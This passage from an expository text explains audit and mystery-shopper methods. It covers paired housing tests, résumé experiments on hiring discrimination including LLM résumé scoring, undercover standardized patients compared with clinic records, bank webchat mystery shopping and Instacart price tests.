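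The gross measure of discrimination is the 27.5%, the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. It would be well above zero even if no agent discriminated, because chance would favour each tester about equally often. The net measure subtracts the reverse cases:

net measure = share favouring the white tester − share favouring the minority tester

The difference is 27.5% − 18.5%, or 9.0 percentage points. If chance explains all the pairs in which the Black tester was favoured (18.5%), and chance favoured white testers just as often, then agents discriminated against the Black tester in about 9% of pairs, and chance explains the rest of the 27.5%.

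But some reverse cases may not be due to chance. Some agents steer white customers away from Black neighbourhoods, and so mention homes there only to the Black tester. Suppose steering explains 4 of the 18.5 points. Chance would then account for only 14.5 points on each side, and discrimination against the Black tester would be 13 points, not 9. The net measure understates discrimination whenever agents deliberately favour different groups in different places.

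Researchers can measure the effect of chance directly by sending three testers, two of the same race, and seeing how often the agent treats those two differently. A pilot study did this and found no evidence that the net measure was too low. Pitingolo and Ross also argue that steering is too rare to explain the large difference between the two measures. Their case for the net measure is persuasive for the market as a whole, though the pilot study covered only two cities.

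The same figures show how little a single test can prove about a particular landlord. In 3.0% of Black–white rental visits, only the white tester heard of any available home. In 2.1%, only the Black tester did. If the 2.1% is a fair guide to chance, about 70% of the refusals that look like racial discrimination were bad luck. (The remaining 0.9 points could themselves be chance, so this is only an illustration.)

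Sending a second pair of testers helps a great deal. Suppose agents who discriminate do so every time, and chance alone produces a suspicious result in 2.1% of visits. Then 0.9% of agencies would fail both tests because they discriminate, and about 0.04% (2.1% of 2.1%) would fail both by chance. About 95% of the agencies that failed both tests would therefore be discriminating.

Groups that enforce the law can choose a landlord they suspect and test that landlord repeatedly, whereas a research study spreads its tests over many landlords. HUD's *Fair Housing Enforcement Organizations Use Testing To Expose Discrimination* reports that the Metropolitan Milwaukee Fair Housing Council ran more than 10,000 tests between 1977 and 2008 and varied its methods for landlords whom ordinary paired tests failed to catch. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires,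 2015) found that many landlords in New York who break the law have changed their practices to avoid detection.

### Sending job applications instead of people

In-person tests are expensive because the organisers have to recruit, train, send out and debrief testers. Written applications cost far less. Researchers can't assign a human tester's race at random, but they can do so for a written application by changing the name on it. However, a letter or email tests only the first response, not the interview or the offer.

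The best-known experiment of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in answer to about 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, giving half the résumés names common among white Americans and the other half names common among Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, or about one in 10 compared with one in 15.

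Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four résumés to each employer. At those rates, four résumés produce only about one call for every three employers, so the experiment could reveal discrimination across two cities but not at any one company. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), wanted to identify which companies discriminate. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. At each company they chose up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, and sent eight applications to each job, four with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones.

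Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and about 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. This is smaller than the gap in Boston and Chicago, perhaps because very large companies discriminate less. Companies also differed widely, and the worst fifth were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

### Naming companies, and how often the list is wrong

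A thousand applications to one company, half with Black names and half with white names, give a rough measure of the gap in contact rates. If the company contacts about 24% of applicants, chance alone can easily move the gap by five percentage points up or down. With the eight applications to a single job, chance could move it by nearly 60 points. Comparing applicants for the same job removes some of this noise, since some managers call every applicant and others call none. A company with an average gap of 2.1 points would still be hard to tell apart from a fair one, but a company with a gap of 8 points would stand out.

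By the usual standard of evidence, a company that doesn't discriminate has a 5% chance of appearing to, so about five of the 108 companies tested would be flagged even if none discriminated. Kline and colleagues instead limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged companies that don't discriminate. At a limit of 5%, they flagged 23 companies. Since 5% of 23 is 1.15, about one of them probably doesn't discriminate against Black applicants, and nobody can tell which.

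A company's absence from the list does not prove that it is fair. The 23 listed companies account for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Most of the loss was at other companies, whose gaps were too small or too uncertain to show discrimination at any one of them. The results are consistent with all 108 companies favouring white names at least slightly.

On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but repeated tests of each company showed that some favoured men and others favoured women. The gap typically differed from company to company by about 2.7 percentage points. A study that reported only the average would have found no discrimination because the opposing biases cancel out, as they can in a net measure. Under the 5% limit, however, the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

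The list would be useful to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work. Its commissioners can file a charge against an employer even when nobody has complained, but they did so only about 13 times a year in fiscal years 2016 to 2019. With so few charges, they should choose the employers against whom a charge is most likely to be justified. The experiment might not be enough to win a case, as Kline and colleagues acknowledge, but investigators could use it to decide which employers' hiring records to request.

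### Are the applicants really alike?

In *The Urban Institute Audit Studies* (1993), the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that matched testers may differ in ways the organisers don't see, such as charm or confidence in answering questions. If such differences run along racial lines, they could create an apparent racial gap in treatment or hide a real one. John Yinger replied that they are unlikely to matter much in housing, where agents ask customers for few details. Researchers later found that adjusting the 2000 housing results for testers' real incomes and other traits made little difference, although traits that nobody recorded could still have affected the results.

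Written applications avoid the problem of charm, but Heckman and Siegelman had a subtler objection that applies to them too. An employer knows that a résumé leaves a lot out, and may believe that the hidden qualities vary more in one group than in another. Suppose an employer contacts anyone who seems likely enough to clear a certain standard. The chance of contact is then

P(contact) = Φ((*q* − *c*) ÷ *σ*)

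where *q* is the quality of the résumé, *c* is the standard, *σ* is how much the employer thinks hidden qualities vary, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. In the table, the employer applies the same standard to everyone and believes that the two groups are equally good on average. The only difference is that *σ* is 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black ones.

| Résumé | White applicants contacted | Black applicants contacted |
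|---|---|---|
| Weak (*q* is 1 below the standard) | 16% | 11% |
| Middling (*q* equals the standard) | 50% | 50% |
| Strong (*q* is 1 above the standard) | 84% | 89% |

The employer expects fewer Black applicants to have unusually good or unusually bad hidden qualities. An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually good ones to get through, so a researcher who sent only weak résumés would find discrimination against Black applicants. Only unusually bad ones would hurt an applicant with a strong résumé, so a researcher who sent only strong résumés would find discrimination in favor of Black applicants.

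David Neumark's reply, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), was to send résumés of different quality and use the pattern in such a table. Improving a résumé from weak to middling raises the contact rate by 34 points for white applicants and 39 for Black ones. If employers value a given improvement equally whoever sends the résumé, *σ* must be smaller for Black applicants, because their contact rate rises more. Researchers can then estimate the two values of *σ* and check whether they explain the whole gap.

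Neumark applied this to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and found stronger evidence of discrimination than they had. In their experiment, a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names. On Neumark's assumption, employers must have thought that hidden qualities varied more among Black applicants. Because employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten, that belief should have helped Black applicants, so something else must have held them back by more than the raw gap suggests. But the assumption may be wrong here, because employers may have stopped reading when they saw a Black name, which would also explain why a better résumé made little difference.

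Other experiments have held up less well. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Judith Rich reanalysed the studies that had varied their applicants' quality. The housing results remained after the correction, but just over half of the hiring estimates shrank to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This may be partly because the corrected estimates are less precise. Still, researchers planning new experiments should vary the quality of the applications, which costs almost nothing.

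The criticism matters less to a regulator than to an economist. An employer who contacts fewer Black applicants because of a belief about how much Black people vary has still treated them differently because of race. Kline and colleagues note that American employment law generally forbids this, whether the motive is dislike or a statistical guess.

### Who can sue, and who pays for the tests

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a housing tester can sue a landlord who lies to her about vacancies because of race. A company near Richmond, Virginia, had told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no flats available, while telling a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to tell "any person" because of race that a home isn't available when it is. The court held that this gave Coleman a right to the truth, so the lie harmed her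 even if she had never meant to rent and had expected to be lied to. The white tester couldn't sue on the same ground because the company had told him the truth.

The court also let the local fair housing group sue, because dealing with the company's discrimination had drained its resources. That part of the decision has been less secure since 2024, when the court called *Havens* an unusual case and refused to extend it to a group of doctors who had spent money opposing an abortion drug. The law is even less settled in hiring, where Kline and colleagues describe the legal position of groups that test employers as unresolved.

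The right to sue is of little use to a group that can't afford testers. Many local groups depend on HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program, a federal grant scheme. HUD tried to cancel some of these grants in 2025. In July 2026 it announced a complete overhaul of the scheme (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*, Reuters). HUD had typically awarded more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000 each. It now planned to spend $46 million of the programme's $56 million on five grants, including $25 million for a law school. Indiana's only fair housing group said it would close if a legal challenge failed (Herron and Allard, 2026, *HUD's new rule threatens Indiana's only fair housing nonprofit*).

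On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in Boston blocked the plan because HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for it. HUD had said the changes would modernise the programme and open it to more applicants. The ruling protects the groups for now, but most had already cut services and some had closed for a time, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The Alliance (NFHA) represents these groups and was one of the plaintiffs.

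Private groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. This doesn't show that discrimination fell, since a group that has laid off staff takes fewer complaints. The figures also leave out complaints to HUD itself, which for the first time refused to give NFHA its data. A new national study could show whether discrimination has fallen, because it wouldn't depend on people complaining, but the most recent one is from 2012.

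### Matched applicants for AI recruiters

Researchers can give the same résumés to an AI system. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' race and sex assigned at random. Among applicants with similar experience, education and skills, the models gave women higher scores than men and gave Black men lower scores. If an employer interviewed everyone above a certain score, these differences would change an applicant's chances by roughly one to three percentage points, about as much as a Black name did in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

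Comparing all Black applicants with all white ones could have missed much of this, because the penalty for Black men and the advantage for women would partly cancel out. Companies have since replaced all five models with newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what an applicant would face today. The method is still good, and anyone with access to a new model can repeat the experiment in days.

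Some of the difficulties with human testers disappear when an AI system scores résumés. A researcher can submit an identical résumé twice under the same name to see how much the score varies by chance. In the housing studies, measuring chance variation took three testers and three visits. The researcher also sees the score, not just whether the employer called. Heckman and Siegelman's second objection depends on a pass mark, so it is much weaker when the researcher compares average scores. It applies again if the researcher converts those scores into chances of an interview.

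However, An and colleagues wrote the instructions for the models they tested. An employer may use different instructions, add software that filters applications first, or let a recruiter overrule the result. To find out how a particular employer treats applicants, testers would have to submit applications from invented people through its website, as Kline and colleagues did, if the law and the site's terms allow it. They would then learn whom the employer contacted, but not whether a person or a program had rejected the others. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap varied little with which outside company ran an employer's hiring website, so screening programs probably didn't explain the differences between employers. They published that result in June 2022, before recruiters could screen résumés with modern chatbots.

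## Undercover patients: clinic visits compared with the clinic's own records

Doctors write a note about every patient they see, including actors posing as patients. Each undercover visit therefore produces two accounts of the same appointment, which researchers can compare item by item. They have made enough of these comparisons to show how far a clinic's records can be trusted.

### Training the patient

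Researchers begin by choosing an illness. For their study in India, *In urban and rural India, a standardized patient study showed low levels*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2012) wanted common conditions with an agreed treatment and symptoms an actor could describe without having to show them. According to the World Bank's *Shocking facts about primary health care in India, and their implications*, they chose asthma, unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack), and dysentery in a child who had stayed at home.

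Because the researchers invent the case, they can use medical guidelines to decide in advance which questions and treatment are right, without relying on a doctor's diagnosis that might be wrong.

Each of the 22 Indian actors trained for 150 hours. They learned their character's background, answers to questions a clinician might ask, and how to remember the visit. Other projects use much less training. Actors in New Jersey had eight hours of in-person training, according to Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care, Documentation*.

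Actors posing as patients can misremember a visit, so Luck and Peabody (2002) hid recorders on the actors in their study, *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*. Right after each visit to one of four Californian clinics, the actor marked 35 to 45 items as done or not done, such as whether the doctor asked about smoking. Someone else scored a transcript of the recording on the same items. Across 40 visits, the actor and the transcript scorer agreed on 91% of items. They would have agreed on about 53% by chance.

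The actors noted 95% of the items the recordings confirmed, but also ticked 15% of the items the recordings showed the doctor had skipped. The researchers had told the actors to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt. An audio recording can't confirm a silent examination, so the study left out items that only the actor could have seen.

### Three scores for the same doctors

John Peabody, a doctor in San Francisco, and his colleagues used such visits to test two cheaper ways of judging doctors: reading their charts, and asking what they would do in a written case that matched the actor's. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) covers 20 doctors at two hospitals for military veterans, each of whom saw eight undercover patients. *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors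 at four sites. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* applied it to preventive care, such as vaccination, in 480 visits. The scores are the percentage of recommended steps that the doctors took.

| Study | Undercover patients | Written cases | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 116 doctors | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| Preventive care, 71 doctors | 57% | 54% | 46% |

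The charts understated the doctors' performance by about ten points, because doctors don't write down everything they do. In another of Peabody's studies, charts were wrong about the diagnosis 43% of the time and correctly noted a patient's second illness in only 27% of cases, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004).

Charts also contain care that never happened. Luck, Peabody and colleagues, in *How well does chart abstraction measure quality*, examined 160 visits in which doctors scored 68% by the actors' checklists and 54% by their charts. The charts included 70% of the necessary care that the actors reported. They also included 19% of the necessary care that, according to the actors, the doctor had not given. If *d* is the share of necessary care that a doctor gives, then

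chart score = 0.70*d* + 0.19(1 − *d*)

With *d* at 68%, the first part is 48 points and the second is 6, which add up to the published 54%. So about a ninth of the chart score was credit for care the actors said they hadn't received.

If these error rates were the same for every doctor, a doctor who gave 90% of the necessary care would score 65% on their charts, and one who gave 20% would score 29%. The gap between them would shrink from 70 points to 36, so a regulator that relied on charts would find it hard to identify the doctors giving the worst care.

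Some of the chart entries that looked invented were probably the actors' mistakes. At the error rates Luck and Peabody measured, about one in ten items that an actor marks as not done were actually done. Charts would correctly include most of those, which could explain about 7 of the 19 points.

Recordings avoid this problem. *How accurate is the medical record* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes by 36 doctors treating veterans with secret recordings of the visits. The notes left out 455 findings and included 181 that did not take place, and 90% of the notes had at least one error. American doctors can charge more for a more demanding visit, and 21 notes justified a higher charge than the recording did, while only 4 justified a lower one. Forgetfulness alone would have produced mostly notes that justified too low a charge. The errors tended to favour the clinic, but that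 doesn't prove fraud, since a doctor might paste in standard wording without checking it.

Even an accurate chart may not show that the doctor missed the point of the visit. An article on OUPblog, a publisher's blog, describes a fair-skinned 18-year-old actor who told doctors she was about to start work as a lifeguard. A third of the doctors gave no advice about protecting her skin, but their charts still described perfectly good visits.

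### What clinicians know and what they do

Peabody and colleagues recommend written cases as a cheap substitute for undercover patients because scores from the two methods were only a few points apart. In India, however, the two methods gave very different results.

Das and colleagues sent their actors on about 926 visits to 305 clinicians in Delhi and rural Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India. In the rural sample, 67% of clinicians reported no medical qualification.

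| | Madhya Pradesh | Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were fully correct | 12% | 22% |
| Correct treatment | 30% | 46% |

Clinicians in Madhya Pradesh gave a diagnosis in a third of visits, and about 4% of visits ended with a fully correct one. Unqualified clinicians asked fewer of the recommended questions than qualified ones, but were no less likely to prescribe the right treatment. The Delhi clinicians were a convenience sample, so the city's figures may not be typical.

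To find out whether clinicians lack knowledge or fail to use it, researchers also have to ask them what they would do. Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015) did this in Delhi for *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*. Their actors made 250 visits to 100 clinicians, who handled 21% of the cases correctly. Some weeks after the visits by actors with typical symptoms, interviewers described the same patient to the clinicians, who recommended a chest X-ray or a phlegm test 62 percentage points more often than they had for the actor. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of 47 points in a similar study in China.

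Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, found a gap that could do more immediate harm. They studied 340 clinicians in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, where an actor posed as the father of a two-year-old who was at home with diarrhoea. The right treatment was oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture that prevents dehydration. In interviews, 72% of the clinicians said they would give the salts, though nearly all of these would have added drugs the child didn't need. Another 21% would have prescribed potentially harmful drugs without the salts. In the visits, which lasted 1.6 minutes on average, 72% offered potentially harmful treatment and none gave the correct treatment.

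For pneumonia, clinicians gave the correct drugs slightly more often in visits (13%) than in interviews (9%), so lack of knowledge alone could explain the poor care, and better training might help. For diarrhoea, training would leave much of the problem unsolved, because many clinicians apparently know about oral rehydration salts but believe that patients want something else. *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea* reports a later experiment in India in which clinicians prescribed the salts 27 percentage points more often when the patient expressed a preference for them. Making sure that clinics had the salts in stock increased prescribing by only 7 points.

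American doctors did slightly better in visits than on paper, perhaps because they practise closer to what they know. But many of them also seem to have realised that the patient was an actor. In 27 of the 40 visits that Luck and Peabody recorded, which involved the same clinics and pool of doctors as the 2004 comparison, the doctor reported having recognised the test. A doctor who recognises a test may treat it like an exam. The visit would then measure knowledge too, and the written case would look like a better substitute for a visit than it is. Recognition distorts the comparison with charts much less, because the chart and the actor's checklist describe the same visit.

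A written case can also give the wrong score for an individual doctor even when the averages are similar. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* compared undercover visits in seven Chinese cities with computer-simulated cases given to the same clinicians. Agreement between the two scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.37 for taking a medical history, 0.27 for physical examination and about zero for ordering tests. The researchers could match only 146 of their 720 visits to a computer score, so these figures are rough.

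### How often clinicians recognise the actor

Recognition rates vary enormously, partly because researchers measure them differently.

| Place | Visits in which clinicians suspected an actor |
|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | None |
| Delhi, Das and colleagues' 2012 study | Under 1% |
| Delhi, tuberculosis study | 4.7% of 232 |
| New Jersey | 19 of the 92 for which clinicians replied |
| California | 27 of 40 |

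In poorer countries, researchers usually contact the clinicians after the visits, ask whether they suspected anyone, and check the suspect's age, sex and symptoms against the actor's. *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care* (Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues, 2019) reports that in most studies using this check, clinicians correctly suspected 5% of the actors or fewer. On OUPblog, Americans who run undercover-patient studies put their own detection rates at 10–15%.

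In New Jersey, Schwartz and colleagues emailed clinicians after each visit to tell them they had seen an actor and ask whether they had believed the patient was real. Some clinicians may have decided that the patient was odd only after learning that he was an actor. Clinicians didn't reply about 125 of the 217 visits, so the share of visits that raised suspicion could be anywhere from 9%, if none of those 125 did, to 66%, if all of them did.

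Luck and Peabody connect recognition in California with the doctors' consent to the study. Consent can't be the whole explanation, because the clinicians in the Delhi tuberculosis study had also agreed to take part and recognised few actors. A new patient may stand out more in an American clinic with a settled list of patients. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) found that 48 of 128 articles gave no information on recognition, so they can't be compared in this way.

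Schwartz and colleagues tested whether visits went differently when clinicians recognised the actor. Clinicians who suspected an actor performed about as well as those who didn't and those who never replied. This is reassuring, but the study had only 19 suspected visits and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What the visits cost, and what they can't test

Few studies publish their costs. In New Jersey, two additional visits to a clinician cost about $700, including feedback and coaching but not overheads. Each visit therefore cost about $350, roughly as much as an FDA check on whether a shop sells tobacco to young people.

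The undercover visits and feedback may have improved care somewhat, as well as measured it. After the feedback, clinicians took 56% of the expected steps, up from 46%, and the share who gave proper advice on quitting smoking rose from 24% to 58%. Invented entries in the notes fell only from 18% to 16%. No group of clinicians had undercover visits without feedback, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the gains.

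Actors can't fake a broken leg or a heart murmur, and they shouldn't undergo an invasive test for an illness they don't have. The actors in *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study of asthma care in rural China, had a health check beforehand and learned set phrases for refusing such procedures. Props can slightly widen the choice of cases. Some actors in Daniels and colleagues' Indian data carried an abnormal chest X-ray or a positive laboratory result. Still, 92% of the studies in the 2025 review took place in outpatient clinics. Care on hospital wards mostly needs other checks, such as inspections.

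Nearly all undercover patients are also new patients who never come back. A doctor may sensibly leave the flu jab or a talk about diet until the next appointment, but the checklist will count this as a failure. Wiseman and colleagues cite an American study in which care for stomach inflammation and hip pain was better over two appointments than at the first. Undercover visits are therefore better for checking how doctors handle cases that need action the same day than how they manage a long illness. Maiburg, Rethans and colleagues (2004) tried sending actors to general practices posing as existing patients, in *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial*.

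A single visit may not show how a clinician usually handles a case. In an Indian tuberculosis study that Wiseman and colleagues describe, clinicians who saw the same case more than once repeated what they had done, including any mistakes, about 75% of the time.

### Deceiving clinicians and taking their time

Undercover patients deceive the clinician and take up time that a sick person could have used. The loss is small where visits last a few minutes, as in Bihar or Delhi, but more serious with longer American appointments.

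Review boards, the committees that approve research on people, have accepted several ways to handle deception. Researchers can ask clinicians for consent long before the visits, so that the clinicians are less likely to be on guard when an actor comes, or they can ask a health authority for permission instead. The board can also waive consent altogether, which Wiseman and colleagues say boards have done for pharmacies and for a few large studies of clinicians. Part of the justification is that such studies publish only combined results, so no clinician suffers for a bad visit.

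Most of the studies in this section asked clinicians for consent. In New Jersey, 59 of 64 clinicians agreed to see four actors over 18 months without payment. At each practice, one staff member knew about the project, sent the researchers the notes, and kept the visits out of the practice's bills and quality statistics. But clinicians who give poor care may be the most likely to refuse.

Clinicians who consent to a study may still object to being misled. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* used observers rather than actors, but it also involved some deception. When the 12 doctors learned of this, three withdrew over privacy concerns.

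The American Medical Association, the main professional body for American doctors, shelved a recommendation from its ethics committee to endorse undercover patients. The OUPblog article proposes to win doctors over by treating the results as confidential peer review. Nobody could use them to discipline a doctor or cut their pay, and courts couldn't demand to see them. More doctors would probably agree to take part on those terms. But if a visit showed that a doctor had recorded an examination nobody performed, an insurer could do little more than offer coaching.

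## AI-run services tested by human customers

The Lending Standards Board's *The LSB explores* (2025) reports on 190 tests in which mystery shoppers used the webchats of ten British banks and lenders. The board checked whether financial firms kept to voluntary standards that went further than the law. Its shoppers asked about their accounts or raised money worries, and some mentioned a difficulty, such as an operation, that a careful bank would ask about. They then used a set form to score how easy the chat was to reach, whether the firm had noticed their circumstances, and whether the reply was relevant.

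Some shoppers dealt with a chatbot and others with staff who typed the replies. Of those who used a chatbot, 59% found it unhelpful, including 37% who found it "very unhelpful". The table compares the two groups. The 77% in its first row comes from *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025), an article about the study on the trade news site Credit Connect.

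| What shoppers reported | Chatbot | Member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| The chat was helpful or very helpful | 41% | 77% |
| The firm understood their circumstances | 65% | 74% |
| The firm picked up signs of money trouble | 57% | 73% |
| The firm picked up signs of vulnerability, such as illness | 31% | 50% |
| They felt confident about what to do next | 54% | 82% |

The study doesn't give the number of shoppers in each group. If the groups were equal in size, chance could move the difference between them by about 13 percentage points either way. The 36-point gap in helpfulness is much too large to be due to chance, but the 9-point gap in feeling understood might be. (Credit Connect reports that 35% of shoppers felt understood by the chatbots, but by the board's count 35% did not, so the site probably reversed the figure.) With about 19 shoppers per firm, the results are also weak evidence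 of which banks had the better chatbots.

### Did chatbots and staff get the same customers?

The board doesn't describe randomly assigning shoppers to chatbots or staff, and the way these services work makes a fair split unlikely. Customers usually have to start with the chatbot, and they reach a person only if the chatbot passes them on or the bank has staff available at that hour.

Counting conversations that chatbots pass to staff as staff conversations could make chatbots look worse than they are. Suppose 100 customers start with a chatbot, which answers 30 of them properly, passes 50 to staff and leaves 20 stuck. If researchers count the 50 as staff conversations, the chatbot has 30 good results and 20 bad ones, a failure rate of 40%, although it failed only 20 of the 100 people who used it. The comparison is also biased against staff, who get the harder questions, often from customers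 who are already annoyed. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

A bank could settle the matter by sending a random half of its customers straight to staff. Outside testers can't choose who answers them, but they could randomly assign each shopper to phone or use the chat window, then score the help the shopper eventually got. They would at least learn which route served customers better.

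The board's main advice to banks is to let customers explain themselves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. It points out that 89% of the "excellent" chats allowed some free typing. That figure means little without a comparison, but 74% of the "poor" chats relied entirely on menus, compared with 11% of the excellent ones.

However, the figure for "very poor" chats was only 45%, so more than half of these chats did not use a pure menu. In one example from the study, a customer types that they have just lost their job and may miss a payment, and the chatbot replies twice that it doesn't understand and suggests using key words. A menu would at least have shown the customer what the chatbot could handle. In 78% of the very poor chats, the customer had to make several attempts to be understood.

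### What a satisfaction score misses

The scores in the table are useful, but they measure how shoppers felt rather than whether the bank gave them the right answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that there is no charge for repaying a loan early, she will probably rate the chat as helpful and feel confident about what to do next. Another customer may well rate the chat as unhelpful because the chatbot properly refused to discuss his balance until he logged in.

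Shoppers in EIOPA's insurance exercise made a similar mistake, believing they had received detailed advice when they hadn't. Someone who knows the bank's terms could catch such mistakes by grading saved webchat transcripts, preferably without knowing which replies came from software.

Some of what the board collected can be assessed without judgement. One shopper had to rephrase a question or choose from a list eight times before the chatbot offered a member of staff. Another waited three and a half hours for the live chat to open. Finding the chat window took at least five clicks from the home page in 26% of the very poor cases and in none of the good or excellent ones. A regulator could set limits for such things and check them in a few minutes.

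The shoppers were also unusually comfortable with technology: 70% rated their own confidence with it at ten out of ten, and nobody gave a rating below five. Less confident customers would probably have had more trouble.

The results are a poor guide to today's chatbots, since many of those tested in 2025 could only offer menus and stock replies. Newer language models handle customers' own words far better. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a test by the charity Money and Mental Health in which a shopper told a bank's chatbot about a mental health problem. Within about a minute, the chatbot had passed the shopper to a member of staff, who arranged specialist help without the shopper having to phone. This was one test of a bank that had worked with the charity for years, so other banks may do worse. It also shows that a good chatbot may be one that hands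 a customer over to staff at the right point, which the board's comparison of chatbots with staff could easily have missed.

As chatbots become more fluent, satisfaction scores may become less useful for checking them. A customer can tell when a chatbot doesn't understand the question, but often can't tell when a clear and friendly answer is wrong.

The Lending Standards Board won't repeat its study, because it closed on 31 October 2025. According to its report *Mind the Gap* (2025), Britain's largest banks withdrew from the board's standards for business customers in 2024 and 2025. They argued that the Consumer Duty, a set of rules the FCA introduced in 2023, made the standards unnecessary, although the duty doesn't cover much of the lending to small businesses. Smaller lenders then found it harder to justify taking part, and the board could no longer sustain itself. The banks were free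 to leave, much as a factory in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

### The same groceries at the same time

Testers can check prices without relying on anyone's impressions. Instacart is an American company that sells groceries online for many supermarket chains. In September 2025, the magazine publisher and testing organisation Consumer Reports and two campaigning groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether it showed everyone the same prices.

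Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In four, volunteers from across the country joined a video call, entered the store's address, and put the same 18 to 20 products in their online baskets. They chose to collect the order or gave the store's address for delivery, so that delivery to different homes couldn't affect the price. At the end of the hour-long call they took screenshots, and nobody had to buy anything. For the fifth test, volunteers met in a conference room in Washington.

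The volunteers found more than one price for 74% of the products. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on which volunteer checked. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. These differences partly cancelled out over a whole basket, but basket totals still varied by about 7%. In Seattle, the same groceries cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

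One shopper could not have found this, even by checking prices all day. Suppose the price that shopper *i* sees at time *t* is

*p*ᵢₜ = *b*ₜ + *d*ᵢ

where *b*ₜ is the store's basic price at that moment and *d*ᵢ is whatever Instacart adds or takes off for that shopper. When one person checks twice, *d*ᵢ is the same both times and drops out of the comparison. The difference is *bₜ* − *bₛ*, which shows only that the price has changed since time *s*, perhaps for everyone. When two people check at the same moment, *b*ₜ drops out instead and leaves *d*₁ − *d*₂, the difference in how Instacart treats them.

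Two shoppers may still not be enough. In Seattle, 62% of the volunteers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, 22% at $4.69, 8% at $4.31 and 8% at $3.99. Two people chosen at random would have seen the same price about 45% of the time and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. A test would need 36 people for a 95% chance that at least one saw the lowest price.

The results call for some caution, because only 193 of the 437 participants sent in results that the researchers could use. Others had missing screenshots, for example, or had chosen the wrong size of box. Losing them may have distorted the share of people at each price, but it can't explain why the prices differed. Small differences in timing can't explain much either. If a price had changed for everyone during the session, people who checked early would have seen one price and people who checked late would have seen another. Instead,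 most volunteers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item in the basket. A Target in Minnesota had seven such groups.

The researchers' best-known figure is that these differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it always saw the highest prices instead of the lowest. Instacart says its tests were short and assigned shoppers at random. If so, most families would sometimes have paid more and sometimes less.

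The tests may have cost families more in a way the volunteers couldn't detect. Retailers run such tests to learn how much they can charge, and Instacart advertised that its software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3%. If a retailer then raised the price for everyone, *b*ₜ would go up, but people shopping at the same time would see no difference between their prices.

### Instacart's response

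Before publication, Instacart told the researchers that it did not use personal or demographic data in these tests and that most customers saw the standard price. The volunteers' results are consistent with random assignment. The researchers found no significant link between the prices people saw and their age, race, sex, income or, where they had asked, how often they used Instacart, but they could have missed a small link with only 193 people across five stores. Instacart also said that food brands that advertise with it may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

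The tests also led Instacart to correct its account of how Target's prices were set on its service. Instacart first said that retailers set their own prices. After Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart, Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its costs. A visit to Instacart's website would never have revealed this, but evidence of different prices at Target forced the company to explain.

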